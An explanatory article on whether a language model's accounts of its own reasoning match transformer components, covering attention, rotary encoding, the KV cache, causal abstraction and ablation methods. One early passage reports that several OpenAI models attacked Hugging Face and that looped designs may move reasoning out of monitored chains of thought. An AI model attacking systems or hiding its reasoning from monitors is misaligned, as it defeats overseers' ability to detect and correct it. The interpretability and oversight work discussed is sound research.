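# Can a language model's description of its own workings be matched to the parts of a transformer?

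## The question and the parts of a transformer it names

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), introduced. Users often ask a model how it reached an answer. The reply is a self-account, a statement in ordinary language about how the model processes or has just processed something. Models readily produce fluent self-accounts, but whether these correspond to anything inside the network is a separate question for interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally.

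Suppose a user pastes in a note, "The dentist moved my appointment from Tuesday to Thursday", and asks which day the appointment is. The model answers "Thursday". The user asks how it worked that out, and the model replies, "I went back to your note, focused on the word right after 'to', and kept it in mind while I wrote. I know that when an appointment moves, the new day is the one that counts." Most people who use chatbots will have seen an exchange like this.

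Which part of the network, if any, does this explanation describe? "Focused on" might refer to attention, "right after" to the positional encoding, "kept it in mind" to the KV cache, and "I know that" to the feed-forward layers. So far these are guesses based on vocabulary. "Attention" is an engineer's name for a weighted average, and its resemblance to human attention is not evidence of what a model did. The explanation may also not describe any part of the network. The model produced it token by token, just as it produced "Thursday", after training on a lot of text in which people explain how they found things.

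The answer matters because people use such statements to decide whether to trust a model's reasoning. Similarly, Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that companies check AI agents' chains of thought, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer, for unauthorised actions. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, chains of thought were one of the few means of piecing together what had happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Unlike the dentist explanation, which comes after the answer, a chain of thought goes back into the model and can help to produce the answer. But anyone who takes either at face value assumes that the words match the computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July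 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, gives reason to expect that the words can match only some of it. The paper describes a small set of internal representations that models can report, amid a much larger volume of processing that they cannot.

### One token's way through the network

The model first looks up the token "Thursday" from the note in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the starting value of the residual stream at this position. The residual stream is a vector that the network keeps at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models.

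*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and it does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer then does two things in turn: a set of attention heads brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward layer works on each position alone. (A normalisation step, which rescales the vector, comes before each of them in modern models.)

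An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

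$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in the same direction. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes all the weights positive and add up to one. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key vector, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and very large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely changes its output. The sum leaves out later positions, so no token can draw on text that comes after it.

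The head's output is the weighted average of the values, sent through a fourth matrix and added to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

A head therefore carries out two separable computations. The query-key computation (the "QK circuit") determines which positions the head takes information from. The output-value computation (the "OV circuit") determines what information it takes and the form in which it adds this to the current position. Elhage and colleagues also showed that the heads in a layer act independently and add their results together, so it makes sense to ask about one head at a time.

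### One head, three tokens

In this example, an attention head operates at "Thursday", and the whole input is the three words "Tuesday to Thursday". Each query and key has four numbers, and each value has two. The numbers are made up. The query at "Thursday" is (2, 0, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
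| to | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| Thursday | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |

Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.107, gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is (0.335, 0.665). If the first number stands for "a weekday" and the second for "the word 'to'", about two-thirds of what the head passes on is "to". The output matrix turns this average into a full-length vector, which the head adds to the residual stream at "Thursday".

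From then on, the vector at "Thursday" carries a trace of the word before it. At the end of the prompt, where the answer begins, a head in a later layer could have a query that matches this trace and copy "Thursday" forward. Two heads in different layers would then have jointly done what the self-account describes as focusing on the word right after "to", and the first head put most of its weight on "to" itself. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of cooperation in "induction heads", which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. They found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

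The example also shows that the output depends on more than the attention weights. If the value at "to" changes from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1), the weights stay the same, with two-thirds on "to", but the output becomes (0.335, 0.067), which is mostly about weekdays. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply.

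### Feed-forward layers and the final scores

Once the heads have added their outputs, the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The first matrix lengthens the vector, by a factor of four in the original design. The function $g$ then acts on each number separately; originally it replaced negative numbers with zero. Its outputs are the layer's neurons. The second matrix brings the result back to the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream.

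One common reading, which Ferrando and colleagues credit to earlier work by Geva and others, treats the feed-forward layer as a memory lookup. Each column of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern, and the matching row of $W_{out}$ is what the layer writes when the pattern is present. So "I know that a moved appointment takes the new day" sounds like a remark about feed-forward layers. The literature also calls these columns and rows "keys" and "values", but they are fixed weights, unrelated to the keys and values of attention. A feed-forward layer has no access to other positions, so it can act on the fact that "to" came before "Thursday" only if an attention head has already brought that information over.

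After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando and colleagues write the score of any token as the sum of direct contributions from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. This is exact only if one treats the scale factor in the final normalisation as fixed. One can therefore calculate how much a head directly raised the score of "Thursday". This doesn't capture the head's full effect, because a component can also change what later components read, as the first head in the example did.

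### Position

The attention formula has no term for word order, so swapping the first two rows of the table leaves the output at "Thursday" unchanged. But "from Tuesday to Thursday" and "to Tuesday from Thursday" require different answers. The positional encoding makes attention depend on the order or distance of tokens.

Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding, different for every position. Most current models use rotary encoding instead, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. It leaves the embeddings alone and rotates the queries and keys. Split each query and key into pairs of numbers, and think of each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet. At position $i$, turn the arrow through the angle $i\theta$, using the rotation matrix

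$$R(i\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos i\theta & -\sin i\theta \\ \sin i\theta & \cos i\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

With the pairs written as columns, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is now

$$\big(R(i\theta)\, q_i\big)^{\top} \big(R(j\theta)\, k_j\big) = q_i^{\top} R(i\theta)^{\top} R(j\theta)\, k_j = q_i^{\top} R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k_j$$

The last step holds because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so turning back by $i\theta$ and forward by $j\theta$ is a single turn of $(j-i)\theta$. The result depends only on the distance between the two positions. EleutherAI, a research group, explains this in words in its 2021 explainer on rotary embeddings: if both tokens move by the same amount, both arrows turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them, and with it the dot product, does not change.

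A real head has many such pairs, each turning at its own speed, and adds up their scores. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

The fast pairs can produce a head that responds to position and ignores content. In a simple example, every token has the same key, (1, 0), and the query is that key turned back by one radian and made ten times longer. At position 3, the query is at an angle of 2 radians, and the three keys are at 1, 2 and 3. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the scores are 5.4, 10 and 5.4, and the softmax puts 98% of the weight on position 2, the previous token. The result is the same if the three tokens are at positions 101, 102 and 103. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proposed this construction in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* and found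 heads that closely resemble it in Google's Gemma 7B, including a previous-token head in the first layer. "The word right before" would be a fair description of what such a head attends to.

A vaguer statement, such as "nearby words count for more", has less support. Su and colleagues listed as a benefit of rotary encoding that attention fades with distance, and many people now believe it. Barbero and colleagues dispute it. They proved that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight largest at that distance, and that random queries and keys show no fading on average. In Gemma 7B, most of the activity is in the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning rather than position. So the encoding makes distance available to a head, but training determines how the head uses it.

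Standard rotary encoding also does not change the values. As *RoVE* (2026) points out, distance affects how much weight a position gets but not what the head copies from it.

### The KV cache

The model runs once for each new token of its answer, and in each run the attention heads need the keys and values of all earlier positions. These stay the same from run to run because they are computed from the earlier positions' residual streams, which cannot depend on later text. The KV cache stores a key and a value for every position at every layer, so the model does not have to recompute them.

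In the three-token example, the cache would hold the "Key" and "Value" columns of the table. When a fourth token arrives, the head computes one new query, key and value, compares the new query with four keys, and averages four values. It doesn't need the old queries because, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, only the current token's query enters the formula for the current output. The cache therefore omits past queries and past attention weights, which affects what a model can later recover about its earlier processing.

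According to *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026), the attention work for one more token grows in proportion to the length of the text with a cache, and to the square of that length without one. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head computes about 1,000 query-key comparisons with a cache and roughly half a million without one.

The cache only makes the model faster; without it, the answers would be the same apart from rounding. That makes "I kept it in mind" an odd description of the cache. A standard cache stores "Tuesday", "from" and "my" just as it stores "Thursday", and any selection happens later, in the attention weights of the heads that read from it.

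### How current models vary these parts

The cache uses memory, and most recent changes to attention are meant to shrink it. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counted the designs of 101 openly available models in 2026, with some models in more than one category. Only three used the classic arrangement, in which every head has its own keys and values.

Sixty-five models used grouped-query attention or a close relative, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. Meta's Llama-3-70B shares each set among eight heads and stores 0.33 megabytes per token, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). The much smaller Llama-2-13B stores 0.82 megabytes because its heads don't share keys and values. In models with shared sets, changing one cached key or value affects a whole group of heads, so an experimenter testing a single head must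 intervene elsewhere.

Another 24 used latent attention, which caches one compressed vector per token and layer and rebuilds each head's keys and values from it. In 27 models, the heads in some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, while other layers cover the full text. A model's self-description that mentions a word outside the window cannot refer to direct attention by a head in a windowed layer. Raschka notes that some hybrids, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Ant Group's Ling 2.5, keep attention with a KV cache in only a minority of their layers. Other models use rotary positional encoding in some layers and no explicit positional encoding in the rest.

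Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same layers more than once before producing a token. The immediate complication for matching words to components is that the same head operates several times per token, on different inputs, so a claim about that head has to specify the pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice, and each pass needs its own cache entries because its inputs differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping as well, though Raschka found no official confirmation. Critics whom Kahn quotes fear that the technique will spread and move more of the reasoning out of readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

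## What it means for a description to match a mechanism

The model's explanation of the dentist answer mixes several kinds of statement, and each kind needs different evidence. A model's statements about its own workings fall into four kinds, depending on what would have to happen inside the network for them to be true.

### Four kinds of self-account

A model gives an architectural self-account when it names a part of its design, as in "I use attention." The statement is true if the network has that part, which anyone with the model's configuration file can check. Whether it is true doesn't depend on the particular answer the model is giving. In hybrid models that use attention in only a minority of their layers, the statement is true only of those layers.

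An algorithmic self-account describes steps, such as "I added the ones first." That statement is true if the network computed the sum of the ones digits and then used it to reach the answer. The configuration file can't show whether this happened, because the same architecture can carry out different algorithms depending on its weights.

A content self-account reports what the model was representing. For example, a model might end a line of verse with "gull" and explain, "I was thinking of the sea." *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information for the task, and misrepresentation is possible. In this example, a pattern of activity would meet these conditions if it reliably accompanied text about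 the sea, if removing it made "gull" less likely, and if it could also occur by mistake in a line about a car park. A pattern that meets only the first condition may be a by-product that the model doesn't use to choose the word.

A figurative self-account, such as "something loops", has no truth conditions until someone specifies what it means. It could refer to token-by-token generation, the repeated layers of a looped transformer, an induction head or nothing at all, so no experiment can count against it. Once someone picks a reading, it becomes one of the other kinds of self-account.

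A statement's wording doesn't always show which kind it is. "I focused on the word right after 'to'" sounds architectural, because "focused" suggests attention. It is wrong as a claim about where the first head in the three-token example put most of its weight, which was on "to" itself, but right as a description of the algorithm, which finds "to" and takes the next word.

### A true statement can be uninformative

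A transformer and a recurrent network could be trained on the same text. The recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size state at every step. It has no KV cache, so it loses any information about earlier words that is not stored in the state. Such a pair is realistic, because recurrent language models can perform well. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose memory use and time per token stay constant however long the text gets. Its version with 2.9 billion parameters matched the best English results for its size at the time.

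The training text of both models includes many passages explaining that language models are transformers and attend to relevant words. If asked how it read a note, each model would probably answer, "I attend to the relevant words." Both would say this because their training text made it likely, but the answer is true of the transformer and, taken literally, false of the recurrent network.

Write $T$ for "the model is a transformer", $R$ for "the model is recurrent" and $s$ for the sentence. Bayes' rule gives the odds after hearing it:

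$$\frac{P(T \mid s)}{P(R \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid T)}{P(s \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}$$

If both models are equally likely to produce the sentence, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave nine-to-one odds that a model was a transformer should give the same odds after reading its statement that it attends.

The recurrent network's sentence is true if "attend" is read loosely, to mean letting some words influence the answer more than others. But the sentence is then true of both models, and of nearly any other language model, so it is no more informative than before. It would start to be informative if the two models gave different answers. Even then, a developer might have put the right answer into one model's instructions or fine-tuning data, in which case the difference would come from the developer's documentation.

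Researchers have recorded many models getting facts about themselves wrong, mostly about who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer. The most common wrong answer was OpenAI, which five models gave, including ones from ByteDance and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper suggests that text from the best-known labs dominates fine-tuning data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) has a category for errors about a model's own purpose, design, version or background, which would include a mistaken architecture. No documented case seems to involve a recurrent model calling itself a transformer, so that half of the thought experiment remains a prediction.

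Newer models identify themselves more accurately. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while the older models in the study often misidentified themselves. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning models observe anything about themselves, since a developer can train a model to give its name like any other fact.

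A model's descriptions of the algorithms it uses are open to the same suspicion, because training text also contains many descriptions of how people add. But for these descriptions, there is an experiment that examines the network directly, without relying on what the model says.

### Causal abstraction, on a sum of three numbers

The experiment relies on causal abstraction, a formal relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and on the network have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) offers it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a three-step method and explained it with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$.

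The first step in matching a description to a mechanism is to write the description as an algorithm with named variables. Suppose the model's description is "I added the first two numbers, then the third." For inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$, the algorithm has an intermediate variable $S = x + y$ and an output $S + z$.

The second step is to propose an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network. Here it might assign $S$ to the activations at a location $L$, such as the residual stream at one position after layer 5. This step is needed because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between the algorithm and the network does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

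The third step is an interchange intervention (a form of activation patching). We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations at $L$. We then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at $L$ with the saved ones. In the algorithm, we likewise replace the base value of $S$ with its source value, 9, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If $L$ has the same role as $S$, the network should also output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

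One such result is weak evidence, though. In the move from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), every number goes up by three, so a location holding $y + z$ would also produce 12. A source of (2, 4, 7) separates all the possibilities:

| What the network reads from $L$ | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 |
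| $x + y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 13 |

A network might also hold $x + y$ at $L$ for some inputs and not for others. Researchers therefore repeat the swap over many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which network and algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

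Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ after the swap at $L$, and $A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap of $S$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The score needs to be compared with a baseline, because even a location with no effect would score about 7% in this example, which is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. In a task with yes-or-no answers, the baseline can be around 50%.

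The method can give a negative result. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every" and "no". A transformer based on BERT, which got 88% of the test cases right, partly followed the structure of a step-by-step logical procedure. A recurrent model, which got 46%, showed no such structure.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tested the three-number sum on a real language model, the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned it until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested what it held at each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the description "the first two are already added" fitted better than the other two pairings,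 though not perfectly at any layer. It probably fitted better because a transformer can use $x$ when it processes $y$, but can't use $z$, which comes later.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model was in different states for different inputs, and proposed matching different sets of inputs to different algorithms. The self-account "I added the first two numbers, then the third" could therefore be true of one sum and false of the next. On a second task, in true-or-false logic, single algorithms fitted perfectly on at most half of the inputs, while one combination of algorithms fitted perfectly on 75%. For the addition task, they also found that the hypothesis "the network holds the total and outputs it" scored perfectly at every layer because it doesn't specify how the model got the total, and a vague self-account can pass in the same way.

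### Why "which head?" may have no answer

The example was simpler than most trained networks because it put $S$ at a location that held only $x + y$. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Researchers could find no grouping of its neurons that matched the steps of the obvious algorithm, but they found the steps after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activations.

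Two made-up activations show why. Suppose a network keeps $a = x + y$ and $b = z$ in two numbers:

$$h_1 = a + 2b, \qquad h_2 = 2a - b$$

For the base (1, 2, 3), $a$ and $b$ are both 3, so the activations are (9, 3). For the source (4, 5, 6), $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 6, so the activations are (21, 12). Swapping only $h_1$ gives (21, 3), which later layers would decode as $a = 5.4$ and $b = 7.8$, for a total of 13.2. Swapping only $h_2$ gives a total of 7.8. Replacing the base's $a$ with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. Neither swap does, so an experimenter who tested one number at a time would conclude that the network does not compute $x + y$.

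The variable $a$ lies along a direction that uses both numbers, $u = (1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$. The experimenter can replace just the part of the activations along $u$:

$$h' = h_b + \big(u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_b\big)\, u$$

This gives (15, 15), which decodes as $a = 9$ and $b = 3$, and the total is 12. In practice nobody knows $u$ in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which adjusts one or more directions until the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. Pîslar and colleagues used this method with up to 256 directions and searched the residual stream at all six token positions at once, so what they found need not be located at any single token or in any single head.

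The value along $u$, like the logits, is a sum of contributions from heads, feed-forward layers and the embedding. Sometimes one component contributes most of the value, and the step can be matched to it. If twenty heads each supply a twentieth of the value, the model still performs the step "add the first two numbers", but no single head does. Removing heads one at a time may not identify the ones responsible. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), other heads can increase their contribution when an experimenter disables an important one, and models sometimes run several imperfect copies of a mechanism in parallel.

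A direction that passes the test can also encode something simpler than its label describes. The 2023 paper on distributed alignment search found a representation that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, but this representation broke down into parts that encoded the identities of the two words.

### Several algorithms can pass the same test

A perfect score shows that an algorithm fits, but other algorithms may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many others there can be, using networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as checking that at least one input is true and then ruling out both being true,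 or checking for "the first without the second" and then for "the second without the first".

The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on this network. Both reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways in total to match one or the other to the network. The researchers also started from the network and searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

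As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm method. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but think someone would have to show why. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has since tested pretrained language models from three families on ordinary questions, trying every subset of the neurons in a candidate explanation. Alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. So the problem also occurs in real models, but probably not equally for every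 answer.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations would do so equally well. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same results. This pragmatic standard suits an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it works less well for a model's account of itself, because "I checked for both and ruled it out" is supposed to describe what happened rather than some other process. If the rival algorithm also scores perfectly, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the model's version.

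### How flexible may the alignment be?

Rotating the activations before looking for a variable seems harmless. The definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear transformations, but the test becomes uninformative if the alignment can be any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task.

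The main assumption is that each layer's activations still determine the whole input. A complicated enough alignment can then recover $x$, $y$ and $z$ from the activations, add $x$ and $y$ itself (the step the hypothesis assigns to the network), and translate the result back into activations that lead to the required answer.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem, to networks that could not do the task. In one task, the text introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and breaks off as Kristi hands a mango to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". Flexible alignments reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear alignments came close to 100% only after the model had been trained, and followed its actual performance more closely. This seems to favour linear alignments, but the researchers said they could not formally justify that intuition. In another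 experiment, they trained a flexible alignment on one set of names and tested it on others, and its accuracy fell sharply.

Geiger, Harding and Icard replied a month later. They placed the theorem in a line of philosophical arguments from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who had used loose definitions of computation to show that almost any physical object computes almost anything. They accept the result. Even a contrived alignment shows an experimenter exactly how to control the network, so they say the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they think a contrived alignment lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs and after further training. This criterion would rule out an alignment that collapses on unfamiliar names.

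This also seems the right standard for a model's description of itself, since people ask a model how it works mostly to find out what it will do next. But the standard doesn't specify which alignments to allow. Geiger and colleagues say that researchers had not yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, which makes linear alignments a reasonable default. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter limit in its definition of a representation, which requires linear maps that cannot magnify their input.

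Some limit on magnification may well be needed. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear alignments can also find algorithms that the network does not use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and no later layer uses it. The second makes the verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The layer represents "the man next to the counter" as (−1, −1) and "the woman next to the counter" as (1, −1).

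A linear alignment can define a variable that takes its value from the first number, but changing that variable moves both numbers. Copying it from the woman's sentence into the man's adds 2 to each number and gives (1, 1), so the verb becomes "are". The network then appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs. In this example, a pure rotation could raise the second number only to zero, so the alignment also has to stretch.

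The researchers trained alignments of this sort on the small language model Pythia-1b, each combining a rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates, and the absurd rule passed the test. They also proved that pure rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions.

Nobody would believe the rule about women and verbs, but a plausible hypothesis is easier to accept by mistake. The researchers tested one such hypothesis, that a model carries a one in two-digit addition, on Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 99.1% of such sums right. Their alignment found a variable that behaved like the carried one when swapped. When they deleted the two directions that it used, the model still got 98.8% right. The small drop is strong evidence that the model had not been using those directions to add, though not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts.

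## How to test a claim about each component

The three main tools for testing claims about a network's parts are ablation, activation patching and concept injection. Ablation removes a component's contribution, as in the deletion that counted against the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B. Activation patching swaps activations, as in the earlier test on the three-number sum. Concept injection adds a vector that represents a concept chosen by the experimenter.

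Ablation and patching share a formula, which Ferrando and colleagues write in the notation of causal inference:

$$\text{effect of } c = \operatorname{diff}\Big(f(x),\; f\big(x \mid \operatorname{do}(f^c(x) = \tilde h)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $f^c(x)$ is the output of component $c$. "Do" means the experimenter sets the component's output to $\tilde h$ and lets everything after it run as usual. "Diff" measures how much the model's output changes. A common choice is the change in the gap between two logits, such as those of "Thursday" and "Tuesday".

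### Choosing the replacement

In an ablation, $\tilde h$ is usually a vector of zeros or the component's average output over many prompts. In patching, it is the component's output on one other prompt.

Replacing a component's output with zeros can be misleading, because the component may never output zeros on real text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and random noise can push the network away from its normal activations. A wrong answer may then show only that later layers cannot process the unusual input. Patching in the component's output from a natural prompt reduces this risk.

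It also matters which run receives the patch. Suppose one prompt says the dentist moved the appointment "from Tuesday to Thursday", and an altered prompt says "from Tuesday to later". In noising, the experimenter runs the original prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the altered prompt, to see whether the model stops answering "Thursday". In denoising, the experimenter runs the altered prompt with the head's output from the original, to see whether the model answers "Thursday" again.

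Noising and denoising can give different results. If two heads both carry the information needed for the answer and either is enough, noising one of them doesn't change the answer, while denoising one restores it. If both heads are necessary, noising either one breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

Concept injection adds a scaled vector $v$ to the residual stream at position $i$ and layer $l$:

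$$x_i^{(l)} \;\to\; x_i^{(l)} + \alpha\, v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) built such vectors from pairs of prompts like "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything". They recorded the activations for many pairs and took the main direction in which the two kinds of prompt differed. To check the vector, they added it while the model was writing, and the model began to talk about cats without being asked to.

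Injecting a concept into the network lets an experimenter mark the model's self-report right or wrong, because the experimenter knows what was injected. But a model that has started talking about cats could infer the injection from its own text, so the test has to rule out this explanation for a correct report.

### When other parts compensate

When other heads make up for a disabled one, which researchers call self-repair, negative results become hard to read.

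Suppose "Thursday" leads "Tuesday" by 4 points, of which head A contributes 3 and head B, in a later layer, contributes 1. When the experimenter ablates A, head B reads a residual stream without A's output and contributes 3.5. The lead drops only from 4 to 3.5, so A looks almost irrelevant, although it supplied most of the lead in the normal run. Compensation can also happen without a backup head like B, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the vector. If an ablation makes the vector smaller, everything left in it counts for more.

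An experimenter can catch this by ablating A and B together, which would bring the lead to zero. The experimenter can also ablate A while holding B at its original contribution of 1. The lead then falls to 1, which shows that A's direct effect is 3. Ferrando and colleagues describe a general version called path patching, which changes a component's output along some routes through the network and leaves the other routes alone.

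An ablation also needs a comparison with other components. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tested whether the 52 heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attended most strongly to the first token caused traces of absolute position in the model's attention. Zeroing these heads reduced the traces by 8%, but zeroing 52 random heads reduced them by 17%. Without the comparison, the 8% drop could have been mistaken for weak evidence that the first-token heads caused the traces.

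*Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) replaced the outputs of parts of the attention mechanism with their averages, and it acknowledges that one such result establishes little. Other heads may hold the same information, and the effects of removing parts separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together. The study also lacked a comparison with an equal number of other heads in the same layer, and an "identity" test, which replaces an output with itself to check that the procedure changes nothing.

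If a model's description attributes an answer to one attention head, and removing that head doesn't change the answer, the description may still be true because other heads may have compensated. It is less likely to be true if removing the likely backup heads at the same time doesn't change the answer either.

### Attention heads: "I looked back at the name"

Suppose a prompt reads, "Priya emailed the landlord before Omar rang the plumber. Who emailed the landlord?" The model answers "Priya" and explains, "I looked back at the name." If the explanation describes attention, some attention head at the answer position takes information from "Priya", and blocking that transfer should make the answer less likely.

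To block the head's attention to "Priya", the experimenter sets its score for that token to minus infinity before the softmax. The token's weight becomes exactly zero, and the other tokens' weights rise to make up the difference. In the earlier example with "Tuesday to Thursday", blocking "to" raises the other two weights to 0.269 and 0.731. The head's output changes from (0.335, 0.665) to (1, 0), which contains nothing from "to". The experimenter can also redirect the head by moving its weight from "Priya" to "Omar". If the head copies names, the answer should shift towards "Omar". If the model still answers "Priya" under both interventions, even when they also cover possible backup heads, the self-account is wrong about how the name reached the answer.

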